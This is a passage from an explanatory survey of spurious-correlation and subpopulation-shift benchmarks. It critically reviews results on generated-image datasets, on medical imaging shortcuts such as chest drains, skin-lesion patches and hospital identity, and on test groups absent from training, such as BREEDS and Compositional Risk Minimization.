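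In SpuCoSun, the scene is the core feature and an object is the spurious attribute. The classes are recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure scenes from an existing photograph collection. An image generator added sports equipment, fruit and vegetables, baked goods, or containers to the photographs. In each class, 98.5% of training images contain the same type of object, and each of the other three types appears in 0.5%.

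Joshi and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies for some of them. SPARE infers the groups from what a network learns early in training. PDE starts training on a small group-balanced set and gradually adds more data.

| Method | Waterbirds (4 groups) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.1% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
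| SPARE | 91.6% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

Methods that exceed 90% on Waterbirds reach about 60–70% on the two new datasets. For PDE, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows from 2.1 points on Waterbirds to 7.9 on UrbanCars, 8.6 on SpuCoAnimals and 10.1 on SpuCoSun. Joshi and colleagues think more groups make tuning harder because one setting has to suit many weak groups at once. They also think group DRO can overfit to one small group while neglecting others in the same class.

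These explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate their effects. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that changing the number of classes or groups changes other things too. They also used a different pretrained backbone for their own datasets. SpuCoAnimals is also harder even when the background helps. Standard training averaged only 75.8% accuracy, and groups with the usual background make up about 95% of the weight in that average. The difficulty of telling small breeds from big ones in a photograph may account for much of this.

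As with Waterbirds, the UrbanCars baseline varies a lot between studies. The 56.8% for standard training is much higher than the 28.4% implied by the gaps in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* or the 20.0% that Alavi reports.

A more controlled experiment compared two versions of SpuCoSun whose images are identical except for the cue, which a network can learn more quickly in one version than in the other. In the "fast" version, every piece of sports equipment is a golf ball. In the "slow" version, it may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the other three types of object vary in the same way.

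| Method | How it gets the training groups | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Does not use them | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Guesses them | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Guesses them | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Guesses them | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Labels | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Balanced sampling | Labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow cue did less harm to standard training but made the groups harder to infer. Just Train Twice, for example, first trains a standard model and then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. This works well if the first model relies almost entirely on the cue, because its mistakes are mostly images from the small groups. With a slower cue, the first model already uses the scene to some extent, so it classifies more of those images correctly and they get no extra weight.

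Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods that infer the groups perform poorly with slow cues. This is true of Just Train Twice and SPARE, but not clearly true of EIIL, which also infers the groups. EIIL scored slightly higher with the slow cue and outperformed group DRO.

### Dogs made to order

With an image generator, researchers can request any combination of animal and background. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They filled in a template with a breed, setting, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave it to the generator Stable Diffusion. A second model then captioned each image, and they kept only images whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images, with 3,168 for each pair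 of breed and setting in a split.

Spawrious has two kinds of correlation. In the one-to-one kind, each breed appears in its own setting in 97% of its images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all breeds share one setting. In the test data, every breed appears in another breed's usual setting. A classifier that used only the setting would be right on about 94% of the training images and none of the test images.

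In the many-to-many kind, two breeds share two settings, and the other two breeds share two others. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. In the test set, the pairs swap settings. The setting only narrows the answer down to two breeds, so a network has to learn something about the dogs to fit the training data, but it can do so by learning only to tell apart the two breeds in each pair. In both kinds, the test combinations never occur in training.

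Lynch and colleagues report ordinary test accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. These are their results for a ResNet-50. CORAL penalises differences in feature statistics between the two halves of the training data.

| Split | Standard training | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
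| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 60.9% | 68.0% |

Every method was 98–99% accurate on new images with the same combinations of breed and setting as in training. The pattern of mistakes also suggests that the settings caused them. In the hard one-to-one split, for instance, the standard model most often mistook dachshunds in snow for labradors, the breed usually shown in snow in its training images.

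The difficulty levels are less well founded. Lynch and colleagues chose them by trying random combinations and measuring how well a standard classifier did, and they offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. The "medium" many-to-many split was harder than the "hard" one for the ResNet-50, but the order was reversed for the smaller ResNet-18 (51.4% and 47.0%).

Alavi has since measured worst-group accuracy on the hard splits. Standard training scored 55.1% on one-to-one and 34.1% on many-to-many. Group DRO reached 80.1% on one-to-one but only 40.2% on many-to-many. The best many-to-many result, 46.5%, came from Alavi's own method, which looks for patterns in a model's mistakes, uses an image editor to change the suspected cue, and retrains on the edited images. These splits leave more room for improvement than Waterbirds does.

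### Questions built from real mistakes

Large vision-language models learn from web-scale collections of images and text, so nobody can list the correlations in their training data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They built the benchmark in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
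2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted error, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without it.
4. Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description, and people checked them.
5. Three models answered the question for all 20 images. The error stayed in the benchmark if the cue reduced at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

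This left 124 errors. In one example from the paper, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and a model might answer that it is raining. Each error contributes its original photograph and the ten generated images with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

The last step is a fairly weak test, because a 30-point difference is only three images out of ten. If a cue had no effect and a model got each image right half the time, the model would still show such a difference 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would do so about a third of the time. Human annotators had already judged the cues plausible, so most are probably real, but it would be surprising if all 124 were.

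Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

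GPT-4o's score on the original photographs is low because the benchmark consists of its errors. The other models' scores are better evidence. All of them did worse than guessing, so they must tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. However, these scores date from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 25.0%. Fine-tuning produced a larger gain, raising a small Qwen model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues that were absent from the generated images used to train it.

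Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking past the most obvious cue. It may instead have learned simply to distrust whatever stands out, which works on the practice questions because the cue suggests the wrong answer in every one. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, as one would expect from such a habit. The held-out test also had only about 25 cues.

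### Control, variety and certainty

Like Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spawrious allow control over proportions. Natural photographs mostly don't, which can leave test sets small. The MetaShift experiment had only 144 test images per group, while Spawrious has thousands for each combination.

A large generated dataset can still have little variety. In Spawrious, the template's fur colours, poses and times of day make 72 wordings for each breed in each setting, so each wording produces about 44 images. Photographs found through 32,000 different searches, as in NICO++, probably differ from each other much more. The generator may also introduce correlations of its own. If it tends to produce thicker fur on dogs in snow, for example, the fur becomes a second cue that the labels don't record.

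A generated image also may not match its prompt. The Spawrious filter looked for words such as "dog" in the caption, which doesn't guarantee that the dog is a corgi or that it is standing in a desert. In Alavi's experiments with automatic editing, a vision-language model checked every edit, yet only 14–43% of the edits it accepted had changed the type of background. In UrbanCars, a program pastes in a known background, so this error cannot occur.

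One advantage of generated images over many natural ones is that the backbone is unlikely to have been trained on them. SpuCoAnimals comes from ImageNet, the usual pretraining dataset, so an ordinary backbone may already have learned the correct labels of some of its test photographs. Joshi and colleagues avoided this by using a backbone from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. SpuCoAnimals scores from a standard ImageNet backbone are likely to be too high.

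## What do spurious cues in medical images show?

Unlike benchmarks with pasted or generated backgrounds, medical images contain spurious cues that occur naturally. Treatment, equipment and hospital routine leave visible traces that correlate with the diagnosis. Researchers often notice these cues only after training a model, so the group labels tend to be incomplete.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so a model that relies on drains to detect a pneumothorax will do best on the patients who least need its diagnosis.

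Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification is their term for unlabelled subsets of a class on which a model's performance can differ. They used CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions, and a reproduction of a well-known published model. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set as "drain" or "no drain".

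They measured performance by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore ranked a pneumothorax without a drain below a pneumothorax-free image 23% of the time, compared with 6% for one with a drain. Untreated pneumothoraces can be fatal and treated ones are usually harmless, so the overall AUC overstates performance on the patients at most risk.

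The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relies on drains, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. But some drained cases should be harder, because the drain has already removed much of the air. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some CXR-14 images taken after treatment still have the pneumothorax label. If the air has gone, the drain may be the only reason to answer "pneumothorax", and the benchmark counts that answer as correct.

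It's also unclear how common drains are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report them in 80% of the test pneumothoraces. However, if all three AUCs use the same pneumothorax-free images, the overall AUC must be the average of the AUCs for cases with and without drains, weighted by the number of cases. It would then be 0.91 if 80% of cases had drains, while the reported 0.87 implies about 60%. In the validation set that Izmailov and colleagues used, 300 of 504 pneumothorax images show a drain, which is also 60%. At either 60% or 80%, cases with drains carry most of the weight in the overall AUC.

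### A benchmark with a missing group

Izmailov and colleagues included CXR-14 in their study of last-layer retraining. Their validation set has three groups:

| Group | Validation images |
|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 10,714 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 204 |
| Pneumothorax with drain | 300 |

They scored each pneumothorax group against the images without pneumothorax and reported the lower AUC. The training images have no drain labels, so they could not use group DRO or group balancing. Standard training reached 0.688, and retraining the last layer raised this to 0.716. Sampling equally from the two classes gave 0.713, or 0.725 with a retrained last layer. These gains are small compared with those on Waterbirds, and smaller than the difference between 0.688 and the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured without drains. However, the two studies trained their networks differently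 and may not have used the same test images.

The fourth group, patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, is missing because nobody labelled drains on images without a pneumothorax. Izmailov and colleagues knew of no such patients in the dataset. They therefore argued that relying on drains needn't hurt any group, and that the aim should be to improve the model's performance on images without drains rather than to train it to ignore drains. So they refitted the last layer on all the validation images, without balancing the groups.

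This is reasonable for the benchmark but riskier in a hospital. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lung, and may leave one in after the air has gone. A model that treats every drain as a sign of pneumothorax would raise false alarms for these patients, and the benchmark has no group that would reveal these errors.

### Coloured patches on skin lesions

The ISIC benchmark has a similar gap. Its task is to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones in close-up photographs from a public collection. Many benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them that is unrelated to the disease. Rulers and ink marks can act as cues in the same way, but the benchmark's groups record only the patches. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 9,861 benign training images without a patch, 7,420 benign ones with a patch and 1,843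 malignant ones, with no separate group for malignant lesions with patches.

They report AUC for all images, for images without patches, and for a subset based on histopathology (examination of tissue under a microscope). The last subset is probably harder because doctors mostly take tissue from lesions that look suspicious.

| Method | All images | Without patches | Histopathology |
|---|---|---|---|
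| Standard training | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| Group DRO | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| Garg and colleagues' method | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

The patches inflate the overall score. The AUC is 0.957 overall and 0.922 on images without them. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, these figures imply an AUC of almost exactly 1.00 for benign lesions with patches, meaning that the network hardly ever ranks one of them above a malignant lesion.

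But the remedies don't meaningfully improve on standard training. Their best result on the histopathology subset is 0.005 higher, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Group DRO lowers the overall score without improving either subset. Perhaps the patches make some images easy without making the network much worse at the others. The dangerous case is a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which the benchmark doesn't measure separately.

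Garg and colleagues found evidence that networks detect the patches. Their method sends an image to an "easy" branch of the network if an early version of the model classifies it correctly, and to a "hard" branch if not. The easy benign branch received 99.7% of the benign lesions with patches. Heatmaps of a few sample images centred on the coloured patch for the easy branch and on the lesion for the hard branch.

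### The hospital as a cue

If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, knowing which hospital took an X-ray helps predict the diagnosis. Izmailov and colleagues recount a 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that networks could recognise a hospital by the metal tokens visible in its X-rays. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* reports that the accuracy of pneumonia detection varied substantially between hospital systems, and that later COVID-19 models also relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease.

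CXRMultisite turns this into a benchmark. In it, 90% of pneumonia patients come from a medical centre in Boston (the MIMIC-CXR collection), and 90% of healthy patients come from Stanford's hospital (CheXpert). The smallest group, pneumonia patients from Stanford, has 574 of the 338,134 training images. The test set is a random tenth of the data, so it should contain only about 68 images from this group.

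A useful baseline for Yang and colleagues' results on CXRMultisite is a hypothetical classifier that answers "pneumonia" for every image from Boston and "healthy" for every image from Stanford. We can calculate its scores from the proportion of images with each combination of site and diagnosis, then compare them with those of models trained without group labels. Without these labels, group DRO uses the two classes as its groups, and last-layer retraining balances only the classes.

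| Measure | Hospital only (calculated) | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 98.3% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Mean accuracy of the two classes | 90% | 50.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Mean accuracy of the four groups | 50% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Precision for pneumonia | 13% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
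| AUC | 0.90 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

The standard model predicted "healthy" for almost every patient, which is correct for 98.3% of them. Models trained with balanced classes did predict "pneumonia", but their scores almost matched those of the hospital-only classifier on every measure. They had apparently learned little beyond identifying the hospital. Balancing classes can't remove this cue because it leaves 90% of each class at its usual hospital.

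In their summary of all the datasets, Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for CXRMultisite of 50.1% for standard training and 59.2% for group DRO. These figures are very different from the paper's detailed results, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why. The detailed results are more believable because the various measures are consistent with each other. Those results suggest that class balancing did not help the worst group.

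### Why AUC often replaces accuracy

The standard model on CXRMultisite shows why medical studies often prefer AUC. A classifier needs a cut-off, usually 50%, to turn a score into a diagnosis. When a disease is rare, nearly every patient may score below the cut-off, even if the sick patients score higher than the healthy ones. Accuracy on the sick group is then close to zero, however well the model ranks patients. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, which is why Izmailov and colleagues used it for CXR-14, where 95% of the training images have no pneumothorax.

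A high overall AUC doesn't rule out a shortcut. The hospital-only classifier would score 0.90 on CXRMultisite without using any information from the lungs. A better test compares sick and healthy patients from the same hospital, since knowing the hospital doesn't help tell them apart. Even a good AUC in every group doesn't determine the cut-off, which a hospital needs before it can use the model.

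### Race, sex and age

A chest drain or a coloured patch is a by-product of how doctors treated or photographed the patient. Race, sex and age are different, because disease rates can really vary with them. A model that uses a patient's age may be relying on sound medical evidence. Whether the model should use age depends on whether age has the same relationship to disease where the model will be used, and whether relying on it is fair to the patients.

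For both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Yang and colleagues define 12 groups by race (White, Black or Other), gender, and whether the X-ray has the label "No Finding". Race and gender are almost unrelated to the label, with normalised mutual information below 0.001 on CheXpert and 0.01 on MIMIC-CXR. So these datasets mainly test whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients, rather than whether it relies on a spurious correlation.

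Some demographic groups may also be harder to diagnose, for example because more of their patients have conditions that are hard to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* controls for this by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every group.

An artefact can also cause a demographic gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared how well models detected pneumothorax in men and women on CheXpert, where the share of images with chest drains differs by sex. The difference in AUC was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data by drains (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, though it doesn't prove that the gap disappeared. It is also better evidence that models use drains than the original comparison of patients with and without them. Someone who saw only the results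 by sex might have collected more X-rays of women, which would not have addressed the cause.

### Why balancing helps on CheXpert but not on MIMIC-CXR

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have the same task and the same kinds of groups, but Yang and colleagues found that balancing the classes had very different effects in the two datasets. The table compares standard training with training that samples equally from both classes and uses no group labels.

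| Measure | CheXpert, standard | CheXpert, balanced | MIMIC-CXR, standard | MIMIC-CXR, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.7% | 74.3% | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| Average accuracy | 88.6% | 79.6% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Precision, worst class | 42.3% | 29.0% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| AUC | 0.854 | 0.863 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Other methods that balance the classes do about as well on CheXpert. Group DRO reaches 74.7% and last-layer retraining 75.8%.

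The two standard models have the same AUC, so they are about equally good at ranking patients. The datasets differ mainly in their class proportions. On CheXpert, only about 10% of images have the label "No Finding", and the standard model rarely predicts it. On MIMIC-CXR the split is about 60 to 40, so there is little imbalance to correct. Balancing raises the AUC on CheXpert by less than 0.01. Nearly all of the 33-point gain in worst-group accuracy must therefore come from the model predicting "No Finding" more often, and a different cut-off might have achieved much of that gain without retraining.

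Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy, but it also made the model miss more patients who had a finding. We can calculate from the average accuracy and the mean accuracy of the two classes that the standard model wrongly cleared about 7% of these patients in CheXpert, while the balanced model wrongly cleared about 20%. Only 29% of the patients that the balanced model cleared really had no finding. Missing a disease is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary check, so many hospitals would prefer the standard model despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

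On MIMIC-CXR, worst-group accuracy stays about 10 points below average accuracy with every method. Of the 17 methods tested without group labels, the best reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.7%, only 0.1 points above standard training. A shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since even the smallest group has 7,846 training images. The worst group may contain more patients whose X-rays are hard to interpret, and if so, changing the weights would not help much.

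### Missing and unreliable labels

Most large X-ray collections get their disease labels from the text of radiologists' reports, because checking every image again would be too expensive. Some labels are wrong, and the errors can be more common in some groups than in others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". In MURA, 92% of images with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. A network's AUC was 0.76 for the joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Some of its apparent mistakes were probably correct answers scored against wrong labels.

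SIIM-ACR, another pneumothorax dataset, has better labels because a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax on the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* uses it to check results from CXR-14. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) use it alongside Waterbirds to test a model that first selects the relevant parts of an image and then classifies the image from those parts alone. The outlines show whether the selected parts include the disease or only the tube.

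Group labels are harder to get. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual audits rely on recorded attributes such as age and sex, so they miss problems that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find unlabelled groups automatically by clustering a network's features. On CXR-14, chest drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the method did not separate the known subsets.

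Researchers can also look for shortcuts without group labels. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found that networks could use regions that shouldn't matter. The evidence was strong for chest X-rays, but for glaucoma the AUC did not reveal a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* applied 13 detection methods to networks' features on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, looking for traces of sex, age and race. Three of the methods detected a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Agreement between several methods is therefore more convincing than a single positive result, though a network may encode a patient's sex without using it for the diagnosis.

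A model can do worse on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are harder to see. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four.

### Do the gains carry over to new hospitals?

The results above are weak evidence of how well a method would work at a new hospital. The CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets are random samples from the hospitals that supplied the training images. CXRMultisite changes how often each diagnosis comes from each hospital, but both hospitals are in the training set. A method that passed this test could still fail at a third hospital with different scanners and markings.

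Removing one known cue may not be enough either. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIMM-X* that medical images often contain several spurious correlations at once. Their method tries to separate disease features from several such cues, and it reduced reliance on them in X-rays and MRI scans. As with UrbanCars, though, someone first has to know which cues to separate.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily stop models from learning from a patient's position or text printed on the image. It recommends checking the images before training and collecting less biased data. Combining data from different hospitals can even create a shortcut if their patients differ. CXRMultisite was deliberately built this way, but anyone who makes up for a shortage of sick patients with scans from another hospital could create the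 same problem by accident.

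## What happens when a test group was absent from training?

Many remedies for subpopulation shift change how much each training example counts. For example, one can match the test set's group proportions by multiplying the loss on every example from group g by β_g / α_g, the group's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. A group that makes up 1% of the training data and 25% of the test data gets a weight of 25. If the group has no training examples, α_g is zero and the weight is undefined. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro et al., 2023) points out that many robust training methods implicitly rely on every group appearing in the training data. Group DRO does too, since it can only raise the weight of a group whose loss it can measure.

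A classifier may still do well on an unseen group if what it learned from other groups carries over. Whether it does depends on what was missing from training. The test set may contain something new, such as a dog breed the model has never seen, or a new combination of familiar things, such as a waterbird on land when every training waterbird was on water.

### New kinds of animal and object

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built benchmarks in which every test image shows an unseen kind of thing. They started from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly narrow ones such as "Siamese cat", and proceeded in four steps:

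1. They corrected the class hierarchy. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. In WordNet, umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", and the "dog" branch is 25 times as large as the "cat" branch. Santurkar and colleagues removed abstract categories by hand, put categories of similar breadth at the same level, and gave each category a single parent.
2. They chose a level of the hierarchy. The categories at that level, called superclasses, are the answers the model has to choose from.
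3. They drew the same number of ImageNet classes at random for each superclass. These are its subclasses.
4. They randomly assigned half of the subclasses to training and the other half to testing.

Living-17, one of the four resulting benchmarks, has 17 superclasses of animals with four subclasses each. For example:

| Superclass | Subclasses in training | Subclasses at test |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | Sloth bear, American black bear | Polar bear, brown bear |
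| Dog | Bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Ape | Gibbon, orangutan | Gorilla, chimpanzee |

To check that the task was possible, Santurkar and colleagues gave a version of it to people. Annotators saw 20 training images from each of two unnamed superclasses, then sorted 12 new images between the two. They did almost as well on unseen subclasses as on familiar ones, and on Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones.

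This comparison favours people. The researchers hid the category names so that annotators would judge by appearance alone, but anyone who sees bloodhounds and Pekinese will recognise them as dogs and already knows what other dogs look like. Asking annotators to choose between only two categories can also hide problems with the categories themselves. In Entity-30, a broader benchmark from the same paper, the training images for "fruit" show strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples, while the test images include acorns and corn. A person could easily tell corn from trucks, but given all 30 superclasses would probably choose "vegetable" instead of "fruit".

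The networks had to choose among all the superclasses. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50:

| Benchmark | Subclasses per superclass | Familiar subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen subclasses, last layer retrained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

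Accuracy falls by 29 to 46 points when the test subclasses were absent from training. Retraining the last layer recovers between 58% and 81% of the loss, but it requires labelled photographs of those subclasses, so it can only help diagnose the problem. The recovery shows that the network's features mostly suit the new animals and that much of the loss comes from how the last layer uses them. The recovered accuracies are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the learning rate for this step by its test accuracy.

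Accuracy also depends on which subclasses are held out for testing. When Santurkar and colleagues deliberately chose test subclasses that were distantly related to the training ones, accuracy was considerably lower than with a random split. After they retrained the last layer, however, the different splits gave similar results.

BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift also tests several training methods that make networks less sensitive to altered images, but none helped much. On Living-17, hiding random blocks of the training images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen subclasses from 58.2% to 59.6%, well within the margin of error. Adding random noise instead lowered accuracy to 46.2%, and training on images with altered textures lowered it to 44.0%. Adversarial training, which uses small changes chosen to mislead the network, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.2% to 56.0%. After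 the last layer was refitted, the adversarially trained network was about one point ahead of the standard one, so its features may have been slightly better.

### Rebalancing does not solve the problem

Yang and colleagues included three datasets with unseen groups in their comparative study: Living-17, NICO++ and a version of ImageNet-9 with changed backgrounds. They tried balancing the data while training the features, and separately while training only the classifier. On datasets of this type, each change lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 0.4 points compared with standard training. Balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation.

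Individual methods did slightly better or worse. The table shows worst-group accuracies without group labels:

| Method | Living-17 | NICO++ | ImageNet-9 backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.7% | 35.0% | 76.8% |
| Class reweighting | 27.7% | 25.0% | 76.8% |
| Group DRO | 31.1% | 31.1% | 76.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 26.3% | 38.0% | 74.4% |
| Classifier retraining with class weights | 33.1% | 33.3% | 77.5% |

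Class reweighting scores exactly the same as standard training on two of the datasets because their classes are equally large, which makes every weight the same. The 5.4-point gain from retraining the classifier on Living-17 therefore can't come from the weights, and probably comes from the extra round of training. That gain is about five of the 100 test images in a superclass. No method in this comparison beat standard training on all three datasets.

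### New combinations of known attributes

A model that has seen every shape and every colour might be able to recognise a shape in a colour it has never seen that shape in. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this by having a model name the shape of a coloured object in photographs of a robot arm holding it. In training, each shape appeared in only some of six colours, but the test set had every shape in all six colours, in equal numbers. The validation set also lacked the combinations missing from training, so nobody could tune a method on them.

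| | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Standard training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

The first three methods score about as well as a classifier that gets every combination seen in training right and every new one wrong. For example, if no blue object in training was a cube, then blue always rules out "cube" in the training data, and a network that relies on this pattern will misclassify every blue cube at test.

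Tsirigotis and colleagues' method starts with self-supervised pretraining, which trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image without labels. A simple classifier on these features then guesses the spurious attribute, and further training corrects for it. On this test, the guesses were poor compared with true colour labels, and they credit the improvement to the pretraining. That explanation is plausible, because training without shape labels doesn't reward the network for learning that blue objects are never cubes.

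In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the standard benchmarks. They removed one group from the training and validation sets, left the test set unchanged, and repeated this for each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy with all groups present and its average over the runs with one group missing. CRM is their own method.

| Dataset | Standard, all groups | Standard, one missing | Group DRO, all groups | Group DRO, one missing | CRM, all groups | CRM, one missing |
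|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 43.0% | 87.3% | 42.3% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% | 39.0% | 91.0% | 67.8% | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 63.0% | 60.5% | 80.7% | 63.8% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% | 7.5% | 57.0% | 34.3% | 74.7% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% | 70.0% | 67.9% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO loses its entire advantage over standard training when one group is missing. CRM loses only about seven points. It assumes that the bird and the background each contribute a separate term to how well an image fits a group:

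score(bird, background) = score(bird) + score.

Suppose the training set has no waterbirds on land. The missing score then follows from the other three:

score(waterbird, land) = score(waterbird, water) + score(landbird, land) − score(landbird, water).

CRM first trains a network to predict the bird and the background together, using scores of this form plus a correction for each group. After training, it calculates a correction for the missing group from the training images and treats all four groups as equally likely. To decide whether an image shows a waterbird, it adds the probabilities of "waterbird on water" and "waterbird on land". Without the calculated corrections, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 78.7% to 55.7%.

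CRM needs background labels for the whole training set, and real images may not fit its additive assumption exactly. Its lead also varies by dataset. An older method, which adjusts the network's scores for how often each label appears with each background, reached 75.5% on Waterbirds, about three points behind CRM. On CelebA, the older method scored 57.4%, compared with 81.8% for CRM.

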